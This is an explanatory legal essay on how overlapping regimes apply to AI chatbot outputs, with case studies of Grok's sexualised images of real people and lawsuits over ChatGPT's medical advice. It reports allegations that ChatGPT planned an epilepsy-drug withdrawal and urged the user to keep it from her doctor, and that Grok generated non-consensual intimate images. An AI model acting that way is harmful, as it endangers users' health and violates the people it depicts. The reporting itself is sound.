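# When several sets of rules apply to one AI answer

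## How one answer comes under several sets of rules

Several laws can apply to what an AI chatbot tells people. General-purpose models, the AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that can do many different tasks, answer questions about illness, money, work and other people. Legislators wrote separate rules for most of those fields long before chatbots existed. Sector rules apply to one field, such as medicine, finance or hiring, while horizontal rules, such as consumer protection and data protection law, apply across fields. Since 2024 the European Union has also had a law on AI itself, and several US states have passed their own. Each set of rules is a regime, with its own scope, duties, enforcer and penalties. One output, meaning one answer, image or ranking that a model produces on request, can come under several regimes at once, and their requirements may differ.

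A person in Denmark asks a chatbot, "I had a stroke in March. Can I start swimming again?" The chatbot replies that three gentle sessions a week should be fine by now. The EU AI Act requires the company behind the chatbot to make sure the person knows that a machine is answering, unless that is obvious, and to mark the text as artificial in a machine-readable form. The words "I had a stroke" are health data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what the company may do with them. The advice is based on one patient's history, and software that gives such advice may count as a medical device. If the company has advertised the chatbot as being as good as a doctor, consumer law on misleading claims also applies. If the person collapses while swimming and sues, the court will have to consider product liability.

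Small changes in wording would alter that list. In *Reaching the last mile*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot for stroke survivors and worked through ten design questions, such as what role the chatbot takes and whether it sends messages unprompted. Researchers in human–computer interaction first judged how each option would fare under EU device law, the GDPR and the AI Act. Four legal scholars then corrected their judgements over three rounds until everyone agreed. They concluded that general health information probably falls outside device law, while advice for a particular patient may amount to suggesting a treatment and so fall under it. No regulator has ruled on these conclusions, but they suggest that telling a patient what most stroke survivors can do may have different legal consequences from telling them what they themselves can do.

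### Five triggers

A trigger is the fact that brings an output under a regime. Most triggers are of five kinds.

Whether product rules apply to an AI system depends mainly on its purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, this is the use that the manufacturer declares and regulators then assess. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example that a wooden stick for an ice lolly is a food accessory, while an identical stick for holding down a patient's tongue is a medical device. The AI Act has a similar concept, "intended purpose". According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, this covers the use that a provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A slogan can therefore bring a system under the rules. Marsfeldt and colleagues report that, of the 1,055 customised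 health chatbots available in September 2024, 59% took on the role of a medical expert, and none had approval under European, American or Australian device rules.

Other rules can apply because of an answer's subject, which the user chooses. A chatbot with no financial purpose can still produce something that looks like investment advice, and investment advice has its own body of EU law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, California has a statute on messages to patients that healthcare providers generate with AI.

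Which rules apply also depends on how the answer affects people. When a chatbot summarises a CV for a curious friend, no decision depends on the summary. If a recruiter has it rank forty CVs, the ranking helps to settle who gets an interview, and hiring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case: a customer service agent is subject to little more than transparency and data protection rules, but becomes high-risk once a firm builds it into decisions on credit or insurance. However, a system on the list is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

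The GDPR applies to personal data, which includes any information that identifies a person, even indirectly. That information can be in the question, as with the stroke, or in the answer, as when someone asks about a neighbour by name. The duties are stricter for more sensitive data, and health data is among the most sensitive.

The last trigger is the user's age, location and role. California requires operators of companion chatbots (chatbots that can meet a person's social needs) to provide extra safeguards for minors. The AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside Europe when someone uses the output in the EU. It imposes almost no duties on private individuals, so a clinic can have duties that a patient making the same request does not.

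Nannini and colleagues give a shorter list for AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. In their account, the rules that apply to an agent depend on the field in which it works, the kind of action it takes and whose rights that action affects, and hardly at all on the model's internal design. Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore be subject to quite different laws.

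### Why general-purpose models meet more triggers

The rules that apply to single-purpose software are settled once, at about the time it is sold. A fertility calculator, for example, is a medical device in the lowest risk class and stays one, and it gets no questions about other subjects, such as pensions. With a general-purpose model, any message can make a different set of rules apply, and the company learns which rules those are only when it has to answer.

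Which rules apply also depends on how legislators define the systems they cover. California's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, while New York's covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship. A firm can stay outside New York's definition by leaving out certain features. It is much harder to remove the ability to meet social needs from a model built to converse about anything, although California exempts customer service and some other uses.

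The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal directly with general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly usable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and classify the system as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. The guidelines are a draft and not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. If this position stands, though, a company that sells a chatbot as good for everything would take on the heaviest set of duties in the Act.

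Device law seems to work the opposite way. Marsfeldt and colleagues give general-purpose chatbots as their example of software it doesn't cover, because they have no declared medical purpose. So the "ask me anything" pitch that helps keep a chatbot outside device law may bring it under another set of rules.

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) was one of the first attempts to fit general-purpose models into existing law, covering the draft AI Act, the GDPR, non-discrimination law and the EU's rules for online platforms. The draft of the time would have put the high-risk duties on any general-purpose system that someone might use in a high-risk way, unless its provider excluded all such uses in good faith. Hacker and colleagues thought this unworkable, because these models have an almost endless list of possible high-risk uses, and they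 saw neither the need nor a practical way to assess every one. One of their examples was a parent who asks a chatbot for a funny birthday invitation. They wanted the law to regulate concrete high-risk applications and leave the underlying model mostly alone, with an exception for non-discrimination rules, because bias often enters through the training data. They also suspected that older, technology-neutral laws might cope better with these models than rules written for AI. The final Act matches their proposal only in part, since it puts duties on models as well as on applications. The 2026 draft guidelines come close to restoring the approach that Hacker and colleagues criticised.

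### The main horizontal regimes

In the United States, the broadest rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. These tests apply to AI even though they don't mention it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces Section 5. Every state also has its own consumer law, which its attorney general enforces, and consumers can often sue under it too. According to Baker McKenzie, a company must not mislead people about what its chatbot can do or how far a human is involved, and it may be bound by a discount that the chatbot made up. Kentucky's attorney general has sued a companion chatbot company for allegedly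 failing to protect minors.

The GDPR covers almost any handling of personal data, from a user's question to the logs that a company keeps afterwards. The "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data, is responsible for the processing and needs a legal ground for it. For commercial health chatbots, Marsfeldt and colleagues consider explicit consent the most suitable ground and often the only reliable one. The GDPR also restricts decisions made by a machine alone that seriously affect a person. The Commission has proposed amendments, but Parliament and Council were still negotiating them in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

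The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capability, according to Tristan Marcelin in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act bans a short list of practices. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight. Systems that talk to people or generate content must meet transparency requirements. Makers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, and makers of the most capable models must also test them and report incidents.

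An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Stand-alone systems are high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A system that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The stroke chatbot would be high-risk in this second way if it counted as a medical device of Class IIa or above, which an independent body must review.

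The AI Act is meant to apply alongside the other regimes. It leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from narrow exceptions, and applies without prejudice to EU consumer protection and product safety law. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), trims some duplication with product law, but it is best known for postponing the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from August 2027 for product-related ones. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

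| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026; bans on AI sexual images of real people without consent and on AI child abuse material |
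| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for product-related systems |

In December 2026, the answer about swimming already comes under the transparency duties, while any high-risk duties are more than a year off. Systems on the market before the high-risk dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems that public authorities use, which must comply by August 2030. Companies that replace their models several times a year may get little from this exemption.

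Product liability differs from all of these because it has no regulator and applies only after someone has been harmed. In American chatbot cases, according to Baker McKenzie, plaintiffs typically argue that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn, and add that it was negligent in not building reasonable safeguards. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability law gives a company a reason to ask, before release, which answers it could defend in court, though it does not prescribe their wording.

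### Who owes the duty

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work or service. Nannini and colleagues point out that a chatbot built on another company's model involves two regulated things, the model and the system, which may have different providers with different duties.

Who counts as the provider or deployer depends on where the person with the stroke types the question. On a chatbot company's own app, that company is usually the provider of both the model and the system. There may be no deployer, since the Act does not count a private person as one. If a hospital offers patients a high-risk system under the vendor's name, the hospital is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six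 months and watch for risks.

In a third case, the hospital turns a general chatbot into a tool for monitoring recovery. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the hospital legally becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider loses that role but must still hand over documentation, explain known weaknesses and give technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion can therefore keep a chatbot company's own product out of the high-risk class and free the company from assisting those who ignore the exclusion. The hospital would still have the general documentation that the model's maker owes to firms building on it, but that is much less than the help it would otherwise get.

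Hacker and colleagues had proposed a longer list of roles in 2023. One addition that remains useful is the recipient, who reads an output that someone else requested. A job applicant who gets an AI-written rejection letter is a recipient. Recipients have no duties, but much of the law exists to protect them. Private users have few duties under the AI Act, but criminal and defamation law apply to them as to anyone else. The GDPR uses its own roles, and a hospital that is a deployer under the AI Act will often be the controller under the GDPR.

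### Four relations between duties

Once two duties attach to the same output, they can relate in four ways.

- Same demand: the AI Act and California's companion chatbot law both require a notice that the user is talking to a machine, and one clear notice can satisfy both.
- Added demand: the GDPR requires a legal ground for using the stroke survivor's health data and the AI Act requires a mark on the text, so the company must do both.
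- Gap: several regimes come close to a harm and none covers it, as when Hacker and colleagues found in 2023 that the EU's content moderation rules for platforms did not extend to the models that could write hate speech for them.
- Conflict: obeying one rule means breaking another, as would happen if a state ordered a warning in every answer about a product and a federal rule banned any warning except its own.

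Companies often say that rules conflict when complying with all of them would merely be expensive. Rules truly conflict only if every way of handling a question, including refusing to answer it, would break at least one of them. If any option satisfies every rule, the company can comply with them all, even if that option is slow, costly or unhelpful.

Two prohibitions can never truly conflict, because a company can obey both by refusing to answer. The person who asked about swimming is then left without help. Rules conflict only when at least one requires the company to do something, such as give a warning, keep a record or treat all customers equally. When state and federal law conflict in the United States, courts settle the matter through pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law.

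Legislators have also removed some conflicts in advance. The duty to keep logs for six months could conflict with a data protection duty to delete them, so the AI Act lets data protection law prevail. Checking a system for bias may require data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. The AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data under strict safeguards, and the AI Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models, where the check is strictly necessary. Where rules differ only in how much they demand, a company can also meet the most demanding applicable rule everywhere, an approach called strictest-rule compliance.

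## A sexualised image of a real person

If a chatbot is asked to turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a nude one without her consent, refusing satisfies every set of rules, because several forbid the picture and none requires it. Even so, regulators and courts in several countries are still dealing with the largest such case, involving the chatbot Grok, almost a year after it began.

### The Grok images

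Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). People can use it in its own app, on its website or on Musk's social network X. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Virginia says the trouble began in December 2025, when the company opened Grok's image features to all users. By January, users were making large numbers of realistic sexual pictures of real people, and researchers warned that some seemed to show children.

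The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that scaled up from a random sample of Grok's images on X. It estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives 23,000 as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but a scaled-up sample doesn't support a firm minimum. The three million figure is also only a rough guide to the number of victims, because the group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear and did not separate altered photographs from pictures of invented people.

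Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and the company reacted to the outcry by limiting the image features to paying users. Virginia complains that this "simply made that generation profitable". X then announced changes to stop Grok editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Virginia calls X's statements false or misleading, because the app and the website still allowed such edits. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. SpaceXSI replies that such images have no place on X or in Grok and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

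### What each regime forbids

Six laws matter most here. Where the table gives two figures for a fine, the higher one is normally the limit.

| Regime | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Assess and reduce serious risks, including the spread of illegal images | Very large platforms and search engines | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
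| GDPR (EU) | No use of personal data, including photographs, without a legal ground | Controllers | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Reduce the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly | Services where users share content, and search engines | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
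| Take It Down Act (US) | No knowing publication of intimate images, real or fake, without consent | Anyone | Federal prosecutors | Two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request | Platforms for user content | Federal Trade Commission | Civil penalty of over $50,000 per violation |
| Virginia Consumer Protection Act | No misleading of consumers, for example about safeguards | Businesses | State attorney general | $2,500 per wilful violation |
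| AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | No AI systems for intimate images without consent or for child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | EU AI Office and national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. The Act treats an AI-made picture like a real one if a reasonable person could not tell them apart. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process, so the 48-hour removal deadline took effect only on 19 May 2026, months after the worst of the Grok scandal.

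The two AI Act bans are the newest of these rules. Parliament approved them in June by 423 votes to 57, as part of the AI Omnibus, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers intimate images, video and sound of real people who have not consented, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a general image tool from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material, unless the tool has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways.

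Grok would have had difficulty with this second test in January. Virginia argues that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent anyone from making sexualised images with them. If so, Grok was well behind the state of the art. According to Vergnolle, the team responsible for preventing major harms reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. However, the bans do not apply to that period.

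A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so generating an image by accident does not break them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. That is probably too broad, because private users are not deployers. If a schoolboy makes a fake nude of a classmate, criminal law applies instead.

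The ban on adult images is also narrower than the word "sexualised" suggests. It covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini falls outside it, as would many of the images that flooded X. The Take It Down Act has a similar limit.

### How the investigations stand

The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, and Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats its outcome as open. Her reading of X's risk reports suggests where the case might lead. None of the three annual reports X has published mentions Grok, and one classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that each of Grok's three versions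 is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess.

A fine may be a long way off. The Commission must first send preliminary findings, let the company see the file and reply, and consult a board of national regulators. In its case against Meta over scam advertisements, the Commission took from April 2024 to December 2026 to reach preliminary findings (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

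Data protection law also applies to the images, because a photograph of an identifiable person and a fake made from it are both personal data. X has its EU base in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its lead data protection authority in the EU. It opened an inquiry into the images in February 2026.

In Britain, Ofcom began investigating X in January and published its latest update on 14 October (Ofcom, 2026). The regulator had explained in February that it could not investigate images that people made in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act covered chatbots only in part.

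In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Neither state needs to prove that the companies published an illegal image. Virginia's main claim is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, which is an ordinary consumer law argument. Clubic reports that SpaceX estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million when it prepared to go public.

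### Making, publishing and removing

These laws have the same aim but apply at different moments. The Take It Down Act criminalises publication, so a person who makes a fake nude and keeps it private has not broken that law. The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act deal mainly with what spreads on a service. The AI Act bans apply to the tool, and a provider can break them even if nobody posts a picture. The GDPR can apply both to making the image and to posting it, because both use the victim's data.

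The gap that Hacker and colleagues found between platform rules and the models behind the content matters less for Grok, because one business group controlled the model, the app and the network on which the pictures spread. With most nudification tools, a small website makes the picture and someone else's platform carries it, and the two operators may know nothing about each other.

The 48-hour rule is easy to check because the platform either removed the picture in time or did not. But the clock starts only when the victim asks, and by then others have seen the picture. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two negotiators on the Omnibus, made this point in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), where he welcomed the ban as a way of stopping the images at source. A duty to prevent is harder to apply, because a regulator has to judge what "reasonable and adequate" means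 for each product. The Commission's draft guidelines on the two bans are open for public comment until 8 January 2027. British law has elements of both approaches. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures that stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

The companies and their critics also disagree about who is responsible. In January X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), the company sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. By November it had brought at least three such suits. Virginia says that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a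 feature". A user can be guilty of a crime and the company can still have sold a product that made it easy, and under the AI Act the user's guilt does not excuse the company.

### Whether the new bans were needed

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. Her doubt about new rules is well founded for Grok inside X, because the Digital Services Act already obliged X to assess and reduce the risk of illegal images. If Grok is part of X, leaving it out of the risk reports was a breach before anyone drafted a ban. Regulators could also use the GDPR, as Italy's data protection authority did in October 2025 to stop the nudification site ClothOff from processing the data of people in Italy.

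The argument is weaker for standalone tools. The heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to very large services, and a site that returns a picture to a single user barely functions as a platform. The GDPR can apply to such a site, but a regulator has to build a case about how the site handles data. The AI Act now makes it unlawful to offer the product at all. This also helps in applying the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content but leaves other laws to define what is illegal. On the day the bans took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Those questions are easier to press now that the apps are unlawful.

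Enforcement gives critics of the new bans a better argument. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban began. The tenth, which came under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. Together the ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. But this was only the first day of the ban, and Ireland's AI office, which will handle some of the enforcement, was just five months old.

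The size of the maximum fine may not help much. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures. A site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk €70,000 at most. Even that may be hard to collect. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) describes the difficulty of recovering fines from foreign sites with no assets in Britain. Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a service, for example by blocking it, but only while the breach continues. A site can therefore shut out British visitors for a while and then come back. Ofcom would like Parliament to remove the condition that the breach be continuing.

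So the bans add little for Grok inside X but a lot for standalone tools, whose operators are also the hardest to punish. Putting pressure on app stores and search engines looks more promising than fining those operators.

### Two penalties for one act

With so many authorities looking at the same events, a company could be fined several times for one act. EU law limits this through the rule of *ne bis in idem* ("not twice for the same thing"). Under Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, nobody who has been finally acquitted or convicted of an offence in the EU may be criminally tried or punished for it again. A regulator's fine can count as criminal punishment for this purpose if it is severe enough and meant to punish.

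The EU's Court of Justice set out the present test in 2022, in a case about the Belgian postal company bpost. The postal regulator had fined bpost €2.3 million over its system of rebates, and the competition authority then fined it €37.4 million over the same system. A court later annulled the first fine, and bpost argued that the second could not stand either. The Court of Justice held that what counts is whether the facts and the company are identical, whatever name each law gives the offence. Even then, a second penalty can be lawful if four conditions hold:

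- Clear rules let the company foresee that both laws may apply.
- The two proceedings pursue different, complementary aims.
- The authorities coordinate and act close together in time.
- The penalties taken together are no harsher than the offence deserves.

For Grok, much would depend on how one describes the facts. A regulator could point to three separate failures: X left Grok out of its risk reports, SpaceXSI offered an image tool without proper safeguards, and one or both used strangers' photographs without a legal ground. The companies' lawyers would presumably describe a single decision to launch an image editor with weak limits. The legal separation between X and SpaceXSI may also matter, because the rule protects whoever has already faced punishment and does not automatically cover a sister company.

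The maximum fines under the three EU laws add up to 17% of worldwide turnover, but the Omnibus makes such a total unlikely for a single act. Authorities that apply the AI Act and the Digital Services Act should coordinate, take account of final fines on the same provider for the same conduct, and keep the total proportionate. They may use information from one investigation in the other only if the company agrees, which protects the company but will probably slow the authorities down. Member states can still bring criminal prosecutions alongside the new bans if they respect the rule against double punishment. This could become an issue in France, where Paris prosecutors extended a criminal investigation of X to the Grok images in January 2026. These points are in the Omnibus's recitals, the explanatory part of an EU law, which guides courts but does not create duties by itself. The Charter,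 which contains the rule against double punishment, is binding in any case.

None of this protects a company from authorities outside the EU. Ofcom can fine X for breaches in Britain even after a European fine for the same feature. In the United States, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that a state and the federal government may each prosecute the same act, because each enforces its own law. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy generally does not apply to civil penalties, so Virginia and Oregon can each seek penalties from the same companies.

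## A health answer that names a drug and a dose

The epilepsy drug lamotrigine prevents seizures. Suppose a woman who takes 400 milligrams a day tells a chatbot that she wants to stop, and it replies with a table of daily doses that reaches zero on day 25. As with the fake nude, refusing would break no rule. But here a refusal can do harm, because someone who gets no answer may stop overnight, and sudden withdrawal can cause seizures. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company has acknowledged that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for medical advice.

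### Three lawsuits against OpenAI

A lawsuit in San Francisco concerns a schedule like this one. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026, and on 27 October her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to 凤凰网's *华人女工程师停用癫痫药后死亡 家属起诉OpenAI称ChatGPT指导减药* (2026), a Chinese news report, she had lost her job at Amazon and worried that lamotrigine was hurting her fluency in interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, planned the 25-day reduction from 400 milligrams to zero without any doctor's approval, advised her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment, and supported her when she refused a blood test that might have revealed it. The local medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy and found lamotrigine in her blood at about a fifth of the usual treatment level.

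The New York Times analysed her chat records and counted at least 158 occasions when she expressed worry about the reduction. When she described confusion and memory gaps, ChatGPT explained them as her brain readjusting. She sent and received more than 1,500 messages a week on average in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), which republished the New York Times investigation. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested whether the reduction contributed to her death.

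The 25-day schedule is not obviously too fast by the US prescribing information for lamotrigine, which recommends reducing the dose in steps over at least two weeks. The stronger complaint is that no doctor decided whether this patient should stop taking the drug, and nobody was watching for seizures when she did.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued on 22 July 2026, a year after surviving a massive pulmonary embolism with blood clots in both lungs. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, advised him to stay in a recliner and move as little as possible, and suggested that his dizzy spells would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes. Hours before the emergency, he says, it described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". His doctors thought his immobility had probably brought on the clots.

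The third plaintiff, David Rosenthal, is a 39-year-old from Washington State who went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosages and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026).

OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports in the Winters case. The company gave Wan's parents a similar reply. In an earlier suit over a drug overdose, it also said that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT it no longer offers and that it has since improved the responses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. All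 three health suits are at an early stage, and the claims about what ChatGPT did remain allegations.

### Device law and the company's intentions

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices, and many need its permission before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and let them check the reasons. An answer to a patient therefore does not qualify, even if it includes the reasons. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and became more lenient towards software that gives doctors a single recommendation, but the exemption still does not cover software that advises patients.

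The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software that helps patients manage a condition without making specific treatment suggestions. This policy would probably cover general advice to take medicines on time, but it would not cover a table of daily doses.

Even so, the table does not by itself make ChatGPT a medical device, because that depends first on the use the company intends. Under FDA rules, the agency can infer intended use from labels, advertising, company statements and how the company distributes the product. OpenAI can point to its terms and its repeated statements that ChatGPT does not replace a doctor. But in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions that it described as a way "to support, not replace, medical care". Offering a health service makes it harder to argue that health is just one of many things people happen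 to ask about, although "support" may still not count as treatment.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter showed how far an answer can depart from its maker's intentions in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3, both now old, clinical scenarios and instructions based on the FDA's criteria for software that is not a device. The models stayed within the criteria on preventive care. In emergencies, they readily gave specific advice of the kind the FDA would expect from a regulated device, including treatments that only a clinician could give. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the study's main legal implication doesn't depend on the model. Regulators can miss what a product does if they look only at what the company says it is for.

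Wan's parents could not have sued under the device law even if ChatGPT were clearly a device, because only the federal government can enforce that law. FDA approval might help a company in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaces many state claims against devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. A company whose chatbot has never been through that review cannot use this pre-emption defense.

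### The intended-purpose test in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation relies even more on the intended purpose that the manufacturer declares on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in its clinical evaluation. Software for diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease in an individual counts as a medical device.

Once a company declares a medical purpose for its chatbot, dosing advice clearly falls under medical device law. In the *Snitem* case (2017), the Court of Justice considered software that compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor was considering and flagged interactions and excessive doses. The court held that this function was a medical device, even though the software never touched the patient. It decided the case under the older device directive, but its reasoning fits the present regulation too. A chatbot marketed for adjusting epilepsy medicines would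 be very hard to distinguish from that software.

The risk class would also be high. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in Class IIa, but it rises to Class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as a mistake in withdrawing a seizure medicine could. The manufacturer would need clinical evidence and a certificate from an independent body before selling the tool.

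Such a device would also be high-risk under the AI Act. In late 2025 the Commission published two conflicting proposals on this point. According to Baker McKenzie, one kept AI medical devices within the Act's high-risk duties but combined the two assessments, while the other would have removed nearly all of those duties. The first became the AI Omnibus. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) notes that the AI Act explicitly requires human oversight, whereas device law relies on the manufacturer's accountability and outside audits. When a tool gives a dose directly to a patient, it is not obvious who would oversee it.

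OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom at launch. People there could still ask the ordinary chatbot the same question about lamotrigine. So a company can keep its most openly medical product out of Europe while people in Europe ask its general one for medical advice.

### Practising medicine without a licence

Whether someone has broken a state licensing law in the United States depends mostly on what they did, and less on what they called it. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it unlawful to diagnose, treat or prescribe for an illness without a medical licence. Winters relies on this law, and Wan's parents argue that designing the schedule amounted to practising medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

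California lets unlicensed practitioners offer some alternative treatments, such as herbal remedies, if they stay within certain limits and tell clients in writing that they have no licence. One limit is that they may not recommend stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner has prescribed. The lamotrigine table does this, so a company could lose the exemption because of the table, even with a perfect disclaimer above it.

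That does not settle whether OpenAI practised medicine. Legislators wrote the law for people who treat patients, and the company will presumably argue that nobody at OpenAI examined Wan or chose her doses. It may also argue that ChatGPT is closer to a medical textbook with a dosing table than to a doctor, and that a textbook does not practise medicine. The comparison seems weaker when the software has the patient's dose, asks about her symptoms and adjusts its advice over weeks. Winters makes a similar allegation, that ChatGPT asked whether some test results were his own and offered him a treatment plan for his symptoms.

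Winters does not ask the court to convict OpenAI of unlicensed practice. He uses the law to support a negligence claim. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

- The defendant broke a law.
- The breach caused the injury.
- The law was meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The injured person belongs to the group that the law protects.

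OpenAI would then have to show that it had acted with reasonable care. So a licensing law, which a state board or prosecutor normally enforces, can help a private person win damages.

### Posing as a doctor

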